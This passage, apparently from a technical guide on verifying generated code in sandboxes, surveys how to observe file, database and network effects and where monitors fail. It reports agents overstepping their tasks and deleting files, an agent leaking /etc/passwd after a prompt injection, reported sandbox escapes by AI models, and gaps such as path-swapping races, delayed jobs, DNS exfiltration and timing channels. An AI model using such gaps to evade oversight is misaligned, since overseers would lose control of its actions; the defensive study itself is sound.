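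Seccomp, a Linux facility for filtering system calls, is much faster because the filter runs inside the kernel. It can check a call's number and numeric arguments, but it can't read a file name, which the program passes as a pointer to its own memory. To check file names, the kernel can pause the call and notify a supervisor, an outside process that reads the memory and decides whether to allow the call. This creates a race, because another thread can overwrite a harmless path after the supervisor approves it and before the kernel reads it again. The call then acts on a different file, but the record shows the harmless path.

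For network connections, Sandlock avoids the race by never letting the original call continue. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. In Wang and Zheng's test, this raised the time for a 256-byte message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds. When a call launches a program, Sandlock instead freezes every process and thread that could change the call's arguments, and it refuses the launch if it can't freeze them.

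### Kernel probes and AgentSight

An eBPF program is a small program that the Linux kernel checks for safety and then runs whenever a chosen event occurs. Unlike strace, it can observe a process's system calls without stopping the process and switching to another one each time.

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight on eBPF to monitor AI agents. Some of its probes record process launches, opened files and network connections in the kernel. Others attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL, and read the agent's exchanges with its language model in plain text. A filter inside the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendant processes. AgentSight then links each model response to the system events that followed, using parent-child relationships between processes, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matching file names, addresses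 or commands.

In one test, an agent was asked to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent read `/etc/passwd` and sent it to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which a second language model then identified as an attack. This result comes from a single case prepared by AgentSight's own developers.

AgentSight caused a slowdown of 3.4% when the agent studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project, with three runs of each. The first two tasks include time spent waiting for the language model, which varies from run to run, so the compiling figure is probably the best guide for a verifier that only executes code. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured AgentSight again on similar tasks and found slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%.

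Bao and colleagues also showed that AgentSight can miss delayed effects. Their agent installed a scheduled job that opened a connection to an attacker an hour later. The system's scheduler started the job, so the job wasn't a descendant process of the agent, and AgentSight's filter excluded it. Their own tool, AgentLoupe, labels every file that the agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens or executes the file. It traced the connection back to the agent and added up to 8% to run time, but the researchers haven't measured how often the labels spread too far or get lost.

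If the sandbox contains only the fixture and the program, a simpler remedy is to record every process in the sandbox, not just the program's descendants. To catch a job that the program schedules for later, the verifier still has to keep the sandbox running until the scheduled time or detect the new schedule among the changed files.

The type of isolation limits where these probes work. Before Falco 0.32.1, this security monitor, which uses kernel probes, couldn't observe programs inside gVisor because gVisor intercepted the events before they reached the host's kernel (InfoQ, *Open-Source Threat Detection Tool Falco Adds Support for Google gVisor*, 2022). gVisor now reports system calls to a process outside the sandbox, as its *Runtime Monitoring* describes. Virtual machines present the same difficulty, since a probe in the host's kernel shows the activity of the virtual machine as a whole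 but not the system calls inside it.

### The semantic gap

Researchers call the distance between recorded events and meaningful operations the semantic gap. In the strace output, for example, 3 refers to the report in the first three lines and to the network connection in the next four, so a tool must track what 3 currently refers to in order to interpret `sendto(3, ...)`. Some tools resolve these numbers in advance. gVisor, for instance, can export events with full file paths instead (gVisor, 2022).

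The gap is much wider at the disk level. Hu and colleagues give the example of a write to two blocks, one holding a directory and the other a map of which blocks are in use. The program may have created a directory, deleted one, renamed something or damaged the file system. The blocks don't show who requested the change, so a monitor can't tell whether that user had permission. When several programs write at once, their blocks arrive mixed together with nothing to separate them. To recover the original operations, a monitor would have to reproduce much of the file system's own logic, and any mistake in doing so would carry over into its verdict.

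Hu and colleagues conclude that a monitor should check each effect at the level where the specification describes it. For the report program, that means checking the delivery in the test server's record, where the request and its body are already complete. The ban on other connections is easier to check in the system calls, because any extra `connect` breaks the specification, whatever its purpose. A verifier can therefore use one observation point for required effects and a lower-level one for forbidden effects.

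When a program encrypts its traffic, a hypervisor or packet recorder may record only the destination and the amount of data. Hooks on the encryption library recover the unencrypted text, but only if the program uses a hooked library. A proxy that records requests is another option, but it also has drawbacks.

### Package-analysis

OpenSSF's package-analysis, which looks for malicious packages on public registries, combines several of these methods. It runs each package in a gVisor sandbox nested inside an outer container, and records system calls and network packets. The outer container needs elevated privileges to support nesting in this setup, so gVisor provides most of the protection. OpenSSF publishes the results in a database.

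*Pack-A-Mal* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases in which the sandbox installs the package, imports it and executes it. Each phase can trigger different code. Many packages can run a script during installation, top-level code runs on import, and other behaviour appears only when something calls the package's functions.

The tool reports the commands, files and addresses in the system-call log but not the calls themselves, so Vu and colleagues modified it to include them. They then tested it on a malicious version of `@solana/web3.js`, a cryptocurrency library with about 350,000 downloads a week. They had added another malicious component that sent out files such as `/etc/passwd` and login keys. The tool recorded the commands and connections, and the attacker's server in the demonstration received the keys.

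Because the data really did leave the sandbox, a sandbox with an open network should contain only made-up credentials. A sandbox will also record nothing suspicious from a package that does nothing until the observation ends. Vu and colleagues used the tool's default run time of 10 seconds.

### Recording an effect or deciding on it first

Package-analysis records effects after they happen. This is enough when everything the program can reach is disposable, and it doesn't disturb the program's behaviour. If a firewall blocks a connection instead, the program may give up or take another path, and the verifier can't record what it would have sent. Redirecting the connection to a test server that accepts it lets the verifier record more of what the program does.

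When an effect would reach something real, the verifier has to decide in advance whether to allow it. For files, copy-on-write lets the verifier examine all the changes before merging any of them. Network requests are harder to hold back, since a program often needs the reply to one request before it can make the next. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the verifier approves the run, but they haven't built this.

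Hu and colleagues' proposal goes furthest, since a hand-written mediator checks every command from a generated disk driver before the device receives it. For each request from the operating system, the driver may read limited information, such as which slots in the device's queue are free, and receives a token tied to that request. It returns the token with its proposed command. Each token works once, so the driver can't turn one request into two writes.

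When the driver proposes block 200 instead of the requested block 100, a legality check and a test suite can both miss the error. The hardware that restricts which memory a device may use also misses it, because the data comes from the correct memory buffer and the hardware never receives the block number. None of these safeguards compares the proposed block with the one in the pending request. The mediator holds that request, so it can compare the two and refuse the command before anything reaches the disk.

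A firewall rule that allows the report program to connect to `reports.test` would also let it send the customer list there. To catch this, the checker must be told that the user asked for `report.csv` and must compare the request body with that file.

Hu and colleagues' position paper has no measurements, so the overhead of checking every command is unknown. Their guarantee excludes timing channels, where the timing of a program's actions reveals information. A driver could send only approved commands and still reveal a secret through the pauses between them. It could also do nothing, or always choose the slowest permitted option. The mediator will also enforce any mistakes in the specification.

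### Testing the isolation

Isolation can fail even at a leading AI developer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a sandboxed evaluation environment and reached the internet. Configuration mistakes are a more ordinary problem, and whoever builds the verifier can check for them before running any generated code.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents 51 Python tests that do what hostile code might try. Nineteen look for sensitive information, 17 examine or change files, and 15 attempt outside communication or dangerous operations such as shutting the machine down. The researchers ran them on Dyff, a platform for evaluating AI systems, which already used gVisor and blocked nearly all network traffic. Dyff stopped every attempt at outside communication, but the tests found environment variables containing keys and internet addresses, so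 the developers reviewed whether programs needed access to them. When the researchers ran the communication tests directly on a research laptop, every connection succeeded.

The laptop result also helps to interpret the others. Rabin and colleagues count an action as denied if the test doesn't return the expected outcome, so a test that failed because of a missing library could be mistaken for a blocked action. Running the same test somewhere it should succeed rules out most such errors. Some results are still indirect because the researchers avoided the most destructive actions. For instance, they checked whether the program had permission to change a file and inferred from that whether it could.

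A sandbox that a code comment describes may not exist. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) compares ways of instructing coding agents and uses separate programs to check the results. A comment in one of these checkers said that it ran in a sandbox, but Hickey searched the file and found no other trace of one, and the checker had been running without protection.

Hickey later found a gap in the agents' isolation. Earlier tests had shown that an agent couldn't read protected credentials, but those tests used only the command shell, which ran inside the sandbox. The agent's own file-reading tool ran outside it. Hickey planted a marker in a protected file and confirmed that the agent could read it and include it in its final message. After he added rules for the tool, the agent could no longer read the file. The records of 278 earlier runs contained no attempt to use the tool on a protected path, but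 Hickey notes that this doesn't show the agents were unable to do so.

A sandbox can also be present in one run and missing from the next. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the sandbox for AI agents that run on GitLab, a service for hosting and building software. If GitLab can't create the sandbox, for example because the job lacks the necessary privileges, the agent by default runs without it and its network restrictions, and the job log contains a warning. Administrators can make such jobs fail instead, but that setting only checks for a command named `srt`. A project that supplies its own disk image controls what this command does, so GitLab cautions that the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects.

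A verifier should stop if it can't enforce isolation, as Sandlock does when the Linux kernel is too old to enforce its rules. Continuing without protection may suit a service where finishing jobs matters more. The verifier should also test the isolation before every batch of runs. With gVisor, one quick test is to run `dmesg`, which prints kernel messages. Inside the sandbox, it prints invented messages beginning with "Starting gVisor...". This confirms that the sandbox is using gVisor's kernel, but not that the network is closed. To test the network, the verifier can try to contact a server it controls outside the sandbox, first with the restrictions off and then with them on, and check that only the first attempt arrives.

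## Checking changes to files and databases

After each run, the verifier must identify what the program changed in the sandbox's files and databases. A state diff compares their contents before and after the run. An event trace lists each time the program opened, wrote, renamed or deleted something. Each method misses changes that the other detects, so enforcing a strict frame condition requires both.

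### State diffs and event traces

For a state diff of files, the verifier records the type, owner, permissions and content hash of every path in the sandbox before the run. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. With a standard method such as SHA-256, two different files will in practice never have the same hash. Permissions need their own entry because a program can make a private file readable by everyone without changing its contents. For a symbolic link, which is an entry that points to another path, the verifier should record that path. If it hashed the file at that path instead, it would not detect that the link had been redirected to an identical file elsewhere. After the run, the verifier makes the same list again and reports every difference.

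Comparing file sizes and modification times is faster than hashing but easier to fool. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that gives each coding agent a private copy of a project and later copies its changes back. If an agent rewrites a file without changing its size and then restores the old modification time, the system misses the edit. The only consequence in that system is that the edit isn't copied back, but a verifier that missed the same edit would produce a false accept.

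An incomplete initial snapshot can't be repaired later. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) includes a coding agent's report on a session with a protected file of user notes. The snapshot from the start of the session recorded that the file existed, but not its hash, size or permissions. The agent had a SHA-256 hash from the end of the session but no earlier hash to compare it with, so its report left open whether the file had changed.

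An event trace has to come from system calls, because the text of a command doesn't reliably show its effects. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) tested a detector that searches commands for signs of a file change. A plain `cp` and a short Python command both changed a source file without triggering it. In another test, a command changed a file even though it ended with an error code.

### Three faulty versions of the report program

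A correct run of the report program should produce a file diff with one line:

```
deleted   /work/report.csv.tmp
```

Deleting the copy also updates the modification time of the directory `/work`, and reading the report may update the report's access time. Both changes are harmless, so the diff should ignore them. The three faulty versions below also deliver the report and delete the copy, but each adds something that the specification forbids.

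```python
# A: makes a scratch copy and removes it again
open("/work/upload.part", "wb").write(data)
os.remove("/work/upload.part")

# B: writes the same bytes back to the report
open("/work/report.csv", "wb").write(data)

# C: edits another file through mapped memory, then resets its times
old = os.stat("/work/customers.csv")
with open("/work/customers.csv", "r+b") as f, mmap.mmap(f.fileno(), 0) as m:
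    m[0:1] = b"X"
os.utime("/work/customers.csv", ns=(old.st_atime_ns, old.st_mtime_ns))
```

| Version | Diff of sizes and modification times | Diff of content hashes | Event trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | Clean | Shows the file's creation and deletion |
| B | Shows a new modification time | Clean | Shows that the program opened the report for writing and emptied it |
| C | Clean | Shows that `customers.csv` changed | Shows that the program opened and mapped the file, but not the edit |

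Version A leaves exactly the same files as a correct run, but other programs could read its scratch copy while it existed, and the copy would stay on the disk if the program crashed before deleting it. Version B opens the report in mode `"wb"`, which empties the file immediately, so a crash before the first write would destroy the report.

A verifier could also catch version C from the trace by rejecting any attempt to open a forbidden file for writing. This would also reject some programs that open the file for writing but never change it. Rejecting them may be acceptable under a strict specification. The hash shows whether the contents changed, regardless of which process changed them, whereas strace follows child processes only if the verifier passes it the `-f` option.

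Reads don't appear in a state diff. Linux does keep an access time for each file, but by default it often skips the update if the recorded time is less than a day old. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents overstep their tasks. They found unrequested creations, updates and deletions by comparing the project before and after each run. To find unrequested reads, they had a language model go through the agent's logs, and it agreed with human annotators on 96.5% of a sample of 200.

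Reading files can do serious harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Even a perfect state diff could miss all of the leaks, because reading a file need not change it. The report program is allowed to read any file, but a specification that protects particular files has to be checked against the trace.

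### Staging changes in a separate layer

Hashing a whole disk twice for every run is slow. A copy-on-write sandbox makes this unnecessary, because the layer that collects the program's changes already contains every file the verifier needs to examine. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a simple version called BranchFS. The first time a program modifies a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the layer, and all later reads and writes use that copy. When the program deletes a file, the original remains underneath, so BranchFS puts a marker in the layer to hide it. The Linux kernel documentation describes the same technique for OverlayFS, Linux's built-in layered file system, and calls the markers whiteouts.

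The layer holds slightly different information from a state diff. Version B would leave a copy of `report.csv` in the layer, because opening a file for writing triggers the copy. The verifier could then see that the program had opened the file, even though the bytes match. Version A would leave nothing, because its scratch file existed only in the layer and deleting the file removed it from there.

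Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that also keeps the history. It stores the contents of changed files in one place and keeps a separate map from each path to its current contents, which may be a changed file, an original file or nothing. Renaming a large file therefore only changes the map, whereas OverlayFS has to copy the file. Whenever the map changes, YoloFS adds a line to a journal. Version A would add two lines, one for creating the file and one for deleting it. The journal is not a full event trace, because further writes to a file already in the store add no lines.

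YoloFS replays the journal, compares the result with the original files and lists what the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user can then commit the changes to the real disk, discard them, or leave them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes. By default, YoloFS also marks the journal after every command, so the agent can see what that command did and return to an earlier state. Nobody can undo a read, so YoloFS can ask the user for permission beforehand, and it records the answer in the journal.

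The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter deleted documentation, and in another, a compiled checking tool deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it received a list of changed files after each command, and it detected and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it treated the changes as normal. For example, one script copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original, and Claude Code treated the deletion as part of deployment. The list was complete in all three cases, but the agent had no statement of which changes the task permitted. A verifier with a written frame condition would have rejected the deletion without having to judge whether it looked normal.

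*ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) applies staging to single lines of a program. It is a tool for people writing shell scripts, which are lists of commands that often move or delete files. Each time the user saves the script, ShellVis runs it against a virtual copy of the file system and shows the effects of each line next to the code. Each command writes to the upper of two layers. ShellVis then scans that layer, records the changes, merges them into the lower layer and empties the upper one for the next command.

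In the ShellVis example, a user wants to sort photos into folders by year and writes a loop that runs `mv $f $year`. The folders don't exist yet, so the command renames the first photo from 2022 to a file called `2022`, and the next photo from that year overwrites it. A diff of the whole run would show missing photos and a few oddly named files, while ShellVis shows which line caused the problem and on which pass through the loop. The real photos stay intact, and the next run starts from the original files.

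The prototype isn't safe enough to use as a verifier. It runs on macOS, where Horowitz and Heer couldn't get the operating system to confine a script to the virtual copy. Relative paths lead to the copy, but absolute paths still lead to the real files. The report program uses absolute paths throughout, so ShellVis would let it delete the real temporary copy. ShellVis may also attribute a change to the wrong command when two commands write at once, and it doesn't isolate the network. The photo script took about 3.5 seconds in ShellVis and 0.5 seconds on its own, mostly because of how the script communicates with the ShellVis server.

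### What version control misses

Many developers review an agent's work with `git diff`, which compares a project with an earlier version stored by the version control system Git. This covers only the files that Git tracks. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git misses everything outside the project and any files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. An agent can also alter or delete Git's history, because Git keeps it in an ordinary directory.

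Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, tested agents on a task that depended on a database outside the project, at `/var/lib/inventory/store.db`. They froze the sandbox partway through the task and gave new agents the same budget to finish it from three starting points. Agents that started from scratch solved 0 of 5 runs. Agents that started with the saved code diff also solved 0 of 5, because the diff didn't contain the database. Agents that started with a snapshot of the whole sandbox solved 4 of 5. In the failed run, the agent had the database but declared the task finished without applying the last change to it.

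Graviet, who works for the company that makes the sandbox, and Shah designed this task to put the progress outside Git, so it doesn't show how often that happens in practice. On another task, where all the useful work was in the project's files, agents that started from a code diff or from replayed commands succeeded on all four attempts. In a broader test on five tasks, fresh attempts solved 17 of 25 runs, compared with 6 for attempts that continued from snapshots, partly because the snapshots preserved earlier mistakes. Those mistakes hinder an agent looking for a solution but are useful to a verifier, and a code diff would have hidden any that the agent made in the database.

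### Comparing databases

Hashing a database as a file would show only that something had changed. To find out what, a verifier has to compare rows. The order of rows in a table has no meaning, so the verifier needs another way to match rows from before the run with rows from after it. Most tables have a primary key, a column or group of columns whose value is different in every row, such as an invoice number. A key that occurs only after the run belongs to an added row, and one that occurs only before it belongs to a deleted row. If a key occurs both before and after the run but the values in other columns differ, the program has modified that row.

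*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this method to grade 224 tasks in which agents write code to operate copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other business services. Each task lists the expected changes, with the table, the type of change, conditions on the values and the number of rows that should match. The agent fails the task if the diff contains any other change, unless that change affects only ignored fields such as `updated_at`.

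Such a list is necessary because some columns differ between two correct runs. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) identified these columns for AgentRelBench, which measures the damage agents do to simulated business databases, by replaying identical actions on five fresh copies of the data. Only timestamps varied. Primary keys and generated identifiers were the same every time, so it was safe to match rows by key. If a system generates random identifiers, the verifier would have to match new rows by their other columns.

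A program can hide data in an ignored column, just as it can in an exempted directory. It is better to check that a timestamp lies between the start and end of the run than to ignore it. For a random identifier, the verifier can check that it has the right format and that other tables refer to it consistently. A rule can also fail if it identifies a row by a column that the task changes. Khurdi warns against a rule such as "the ticket whose status is open may change", because the rule would stop matching once the program closed the ticket as required, causing a false reject.

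Both the number of matching rows and their values matter. If the postcondition only requires that a message with a certain text exists, a program that posts it three times passes. A count alone, such as MalTool's test for "fewer records", is also too loose. The AppWorld check in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* counts writes without comparing their values, so it can miss an incorrect write.

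Some database changes don't appear in the program's code. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The database has a trigger, a stored rule that runs automatically when a row changes (unrelated to the hidden triggers in malicious code). When the invoice changes, the trigger also inserts a notification. The program's command succeeds, and reading the invoice back confirms the new status, but nobody approved the notification. The paper's system, EffectMatch, runs the command in a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. As with staged files, the check happens before the changes become permanent. EffectMatch compares the recorded writes with the approved ones and cancels them all if they differ.

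The difference between a state diff and an event trace also matters for databases. If a program changes a price and then restores it, the diff is empty, but a record of writes contains both writes. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), two runs can also produce different records of changes but end with the same rows, because they made the changes in a different order or repeated one. To compare only the results, the study sorts and hashes the rows of each table. It would therefore be a mistake to reject a program just because its writes differ from those of a reference solution.

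The comparison has to cover the whole database. One AgentRelBench task asks an agent to reopen an incident and advance a change request that lacks the required approval, and the agent should refuse the second part. In the main test on three models, the full diff found 20 damaging runs. In 18 of them, the agent had left the request's status alone and edited something else, such as its description. The benchmark that supplied the simulated databases checked only the status columns, so it marked all 18 as successes. Comparing rows alone would also miss a program that gives a stranger permission to read a table. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* also compares user roles, access lists and settings such as how long the database keeps data.

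A comparison can miss changes if the database snapshots are incomplete. Khurdi found that the tool for running database queries silently returned at most 100 rows unless the query set its own limit, so changes further down a table would have gone undetected. The export now sets a high limit and stops with an error if a table reaches it. Exporting a full database of 10,633 rows took about 0.3 seconds, so there was little reason to export only part of it.

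The verifier also has to take the second snapshot before anything else changes the database. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database, runs the reference solution in it, and leaves it in that state. The benchmark's own score is correct, but the paper's separate check read the database after scoring and found the reference solution's changes instead of the agent's. An agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye would have passed that check.

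### Caches, logs and temporary files

Correct programs leave behind other unrequested files besides Python's compiled modules. Many libraries save their own caches, and system services add lines to logs. Each of these changes can cause a false reject unless the verifier makes an exception for it.

The choice of exceptions can strongly affect the results. Do and colleagues ignored caches and any temporary files that the agent removed before finishing, but Claude Code still created unrequested files in 79% of runs when the task was to execute or test a function. The researchers described such files as test and draft scripts. Counting deleted temporary files would presumably have given a higher figure. The researchers also inspected changes to text files by hand to decide whether the agent had intended them. A verifier can't do this, so its specification must define whether and where scratch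 files are allowed.

A baseline run identifies most of the noise. The verifier resets the sandbox and runs a short, hand-checked program that uses the same libraries and settings but has none of the task's effects. Any changes in that run come from the environment, and repeating it a few times shows which file names and contents vary. The verifier then removes the same changes from the generated program's diff. It can often keep caches out of the diff by loading the libraries once before it takes the first snapshot. For example, the plotting library Matplotlib builds a list of fonts when a program first imports it. If the list already exists, it won't appear in the diff.

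The baseline must not come from runs of the generated program. If the program wrote an unwanted backup on every run, the backup would be part of the baseline and the verifier would ignore it.

Each exception should also be as narrow as possible. The verifier can allow one named log to grow instead of exempting all of `/var/log`, check that the log's earlier lines are unchanged, and search the new ones for marker values. It should keep the complete diff and apply the exceptions only when it reaches a verdict. If an exception turns out to be too broad, the verifier can reassess old runs without repeating them. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests how well coding agents continue from another agent's unfinished work, similarly ignores build outputs, caches and logs when deciding whether the first agent made substantive changes, but leaves them in the saved state.

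## Checking network traffic

The verifier can inspect and discard a file change made in the sandbox, but a network request goes to another machine, and what the program does next usually depends on the reply. The verifier therefore has to decide before the run how to handle requests. It can cut off the network, answer the requests itself, replay a real server's earlier responses, or let some requests through to the internet.

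### Who answers the program

The safest option is a sandbox without a network, in which the verifier only records what the program tries to contact. This is enough for a program that shouldn't use the network at all, since any attempt breaks the specification. But when the report program looks up the address of `reports.test`, the lookup fails and Python raises an error before sending anything, so the line that deletes the temporary copy never runs. The record shows only that the program tried to reach the right host, not what it would have sent or whether it would have made further requests.

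A failed connection also makes the program run its error-handling code. In an example from *Fixturize* (2026), which studies how language models prepare tests, generated code that posts data to a search service stops with a connection error because no such service is running. It works once the test supplies a simulated reply. Other programs may try again, switch to another server or save the data for later, none of which would happen in a normal run.

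A refused connection produces an error at once, but if a firewall silently drops the packets, the program waits until it times out, which takes one second for the report program. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of AI agents, describes a sandbox whose requests go through a proxy, a server between the sandbox and their destination. The proxy answers forbidden requests with an error code and a reason, so tools fail immediately instead of hanging.

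A stand-in server, such as the one at `reports.test`, is a small server that the verifier runs in place of the real one. It lets the program finish its exchange and gives the verifier the whole request. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same approach for email, where the grader reads the log of a mock mail server.

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) tests code that calls Slack, Asana and two Google services. The test system intercepts each request before it is sent and compares its method, URL and arguments with the expected ones. Comparing all three catches errors that a check of the URL alone would miss. GPT-4o, the best model tested but now an old one, used the right URL in 78% of the programs that ran, but only 60% of its programs made an entirely correct request. The system also checks each request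 against the service's published specification, because a stand-in service that accepts everything would miss requests that the real one rejects.

Maninger and colleagues don't test how a program handles the reply. Testing that requires a stand-in that answers realistically, which general-purpose stand-ins rarely do. In *A characterisation of system-wide propagation in the malware landscape* (2019), the simulator INetSim lets a program look up any name and connect to any address, but it returns only default content. A program that needs an order number from the first reply can't make its second request.

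A recording proxy with fixed replies can stand in for many servers at once. mitmproxy's *Features* describes how this open-source proxy returns a local file for chosen URLs and an error code or no answer for others. A program's settings can direct it to the proxy, but the program can ignore them. Alternatively, the network can redirect the program's connections to the proxy without any configuration in the program. According to mitmproxy's documentation, a hostile program can get around the proxy's blocking rules, for instance by using a protocol other than HTTP, so the sandbox should have no route out except through the proxy.

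In replay, the fixed replies come from a recording of real traffic. By default, mitmproxy picks the saved reply that matches the request's URL and method. A program that uploads the wrong file therefore gets the same "success" reply as one that uploads the right file, so the verifier has to check the request body separately. Mitmproxy also shifts the dates in recorded replies, because a login valid at the time of recording may have expired since.

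Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware*, show how much the choice can change a program's behaviour. They ran Kinsing, malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, under three arrangements:

- With a stand-in that gave stub replies, it stopped early.
- With live internet access, which they limited to ten minutes over a separate mobile connection, it downloaded more components and started mining after about 270 seconds.
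- With replay, it received the same components, but mining never started, because the recording couldn't reproduce its ongoing exchange with the control server.

In the replay run, Kinsing went on to try other control servers and then the anonymity network Tor. Udeshi and colleagues counted 59 addresses that hadn't appeared in the live run. The program didn't show everything it could do on either the most realistic network or the isolated one, so a verdict holds only for the network setup used.

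The last option is real access to an approved list of destinations. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a policy for the company's coding agent, which may contact expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The rules in *Avalon-M1* can also distinguish between paths and methods on one host. The proxy has an audit mode to help people write these rules, which logs the requests it would block but lets them through. Some tasks need wider access while the sandbox installs software, so the proxy switches to narrower rules before the agent's first command. It also closes every connection opened under the old rules, because the new rules wouldn't apply to a connection left open.

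Giving a program real access is the most faithful test of whether it works with the actual service, but nobody can undo the results. If the program places an order, the verifier can only send a second request to cancel it, and the supplier may already have shipped the goods. Horowitz and Heer point out that even a read-only request can cost money or use up a quota.

Simulation can't fully replace the real service because nobody can predict how an arbitrary server will respond. A simulation contains only what its author knew about the service, so testing against it won't reveal that the service renamed a field last week. It makes sense to do most runs against a simulation, then a few against a test account on the real service with made-up data.

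### What each layer shows

The verifier can record traffic at several layers, and the lower ones are available even when the program encrypts its requests.

| Layer | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The host name and the time | Whether a connection followed, and any connection made directly to a numeric address |
| Address and port | The machine contacted and usually the type of service | Which of several websites at that address the program wanted |
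| Volume and timing | The number of bytes in each direction, and when they passed | What the bytes meant, and how many requests they formed |
| Decrypted request | Method, host, path, headers and body | Anything the program encrypted itself |

If the report program used HTTPS, which encrypts web requests, a packet recorder would show only the first three layers and, usually, the server name, which is sent in the connection's opening message. *Tracekit Box*, the sandbox for AI agents, can read only the host, port and server name on connections it doesn't decrypt. It requires the server name to match the host the program requested, and blocks connections that encrypt the name.

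A name lookup is also traffic, because it can reach a name server run by the domain's owner even if no connection follows. *Tracekit Box* therefore doesn't look up an unlisted host until a person approves the connection. It cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the sandbox's network filter didn't cover. A verifier should answer lookups itself and treat unexpected ones as forbidden effects, as the report program's specification does.

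The amount of data sent can reveal a gross violation. The report is 1,830 bytes long, so an encrypted upload of 200,000 bytes must contain something else. But a different file of the same length would look the same. Connection records without content are more useful for sorting large numbers of programs. *DySec* (Mehedi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) used kernel probes to record connections and other activity while Python packages were being installed, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier flagged 11 packages that the registry PyPI treated as harmless, and a manual check confirmed that six were malicious.

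### Reading encrypted requests

A program that uses HTTPS sends nothing confidential until the server has proved its identity. The server presents a certificate that ties its name to an encryption key. A certificate authority, an organisation on the program's trusted list, must have signed the certificate. A proxy placed between the program and the server would fail this check unless it had a trusted certificate for the server's name.

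mitmproxy solves the problem by acting as a certificate authority itself. The verifier first adds the proxy's authority certificate to the trusted list in the sandbox. When the program opens a connection to `https://reports.test`, the proxy takes these steps:

1. It reads the server name from the program's opening message and pauses the exchange.
2. It creates a certificate for that name and signs it with its own authority.
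3. It completes the encrypted connection with the program, then decrypts and records the request.
4. It either returns a fixed reply or passes the request to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

By default, the proxy also contacts the real server before the second step to copy details of its certificate, and an offline verifier has to prevent this. mitmproxy can also forward large bodies without storing them. The verifier should leave this option off, because it can't search for marker values in a body the proxy didn't store.

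A system often has more than one list of trusted certificate authorities. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* gives separate instructions for the operating system, Java and the Firefox browser. If the verifier misses a list, a correct program that relies on it will refuse the connection and look faulty. Anyone who has the authority's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust the authority, so the key shouldn't be used outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* creates a new authority for each sandbox and restricts it to the hosts whose traffic it has to read.

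Some programs reject the test certificate because they use certificate pinning. They accept only particular certificates or keys for a server, to prevent this kind of interception. With mutual TLS, the server also checks the program's certificate, so the proxy needs a copy of that certificate and its key to pass requests on. For pinned connections, mitmproxy's documentation suggests either leaving them alone or patching the program. A patched program is no longer the one the user will run, so a verifier should usually leave the connection encrypted and report only its destination and volume. For generated code, the specification can instead require the program to read the pinned certificate from a settings file, so that the fixture can supply a test certificate.

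The same proxy can test whether a program checks certificates. The verifier runs the program without adding the test authority to the trusted list, so a program that checks certificates will drop the connection. If the request arrives anyway, the program has switched off certificate checking, and on a real network an attacker in the middle could read everything it sends.

### Attempted, completed and simulated connections

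A connection is attempted if the program tried to reach a host and got no answer. It is completed if the program exchanged data with the real host, and simulated if it exchanged data with a stand-in or a proxy that answered for the host. A report on a run has to keep these apart because they support different conclusions:

- An attempt shows whom the program wanted to contact, but seldom what it would have sent.
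- A simulated exchange shows the full request, but not that the real service would have accepted it.
- A completed exchange means that data has left the sandbox, so somebody may have to replace a leaked password or correct a customer's record.

The program's messages aren't enough to tell which of these happened. When a program asks to open an encrypted connection through mitmproxy, the proxy replies "200 Connection Established" before it has contacted any server. A successful `connect` in a system-call trace likewise proves only that something answered. The verifier has to get the missing information from its own network settings.

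Access logs can be similarly misleading. *Tracekit Box* decides whether to allow each connection before opening it, so an entry marked "allowed" doesn't prove that any data moved. In audit mode, the proxy in *Avalon-M1* lets through requests it would otherwise deny, and logs them as requests it would have denied.

Missing entries are another problem, because a reviewer can't tell afterwards whether no connection was made or one was made but not recorded. If *Tracekit Box* fails to save a record that a reviewer would need, it stops the sandbox and notes the gap. It records at most 20 of its own refusals per second, but it counts the rest.

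### Counting requests

When a reply gets lost, the program can't tell whether the server acted on the request, and many network libraries automatically resend it. Repeating a download does little harm, but repeating a payment charges the customer twice, so the number of requests is part of the required effect.

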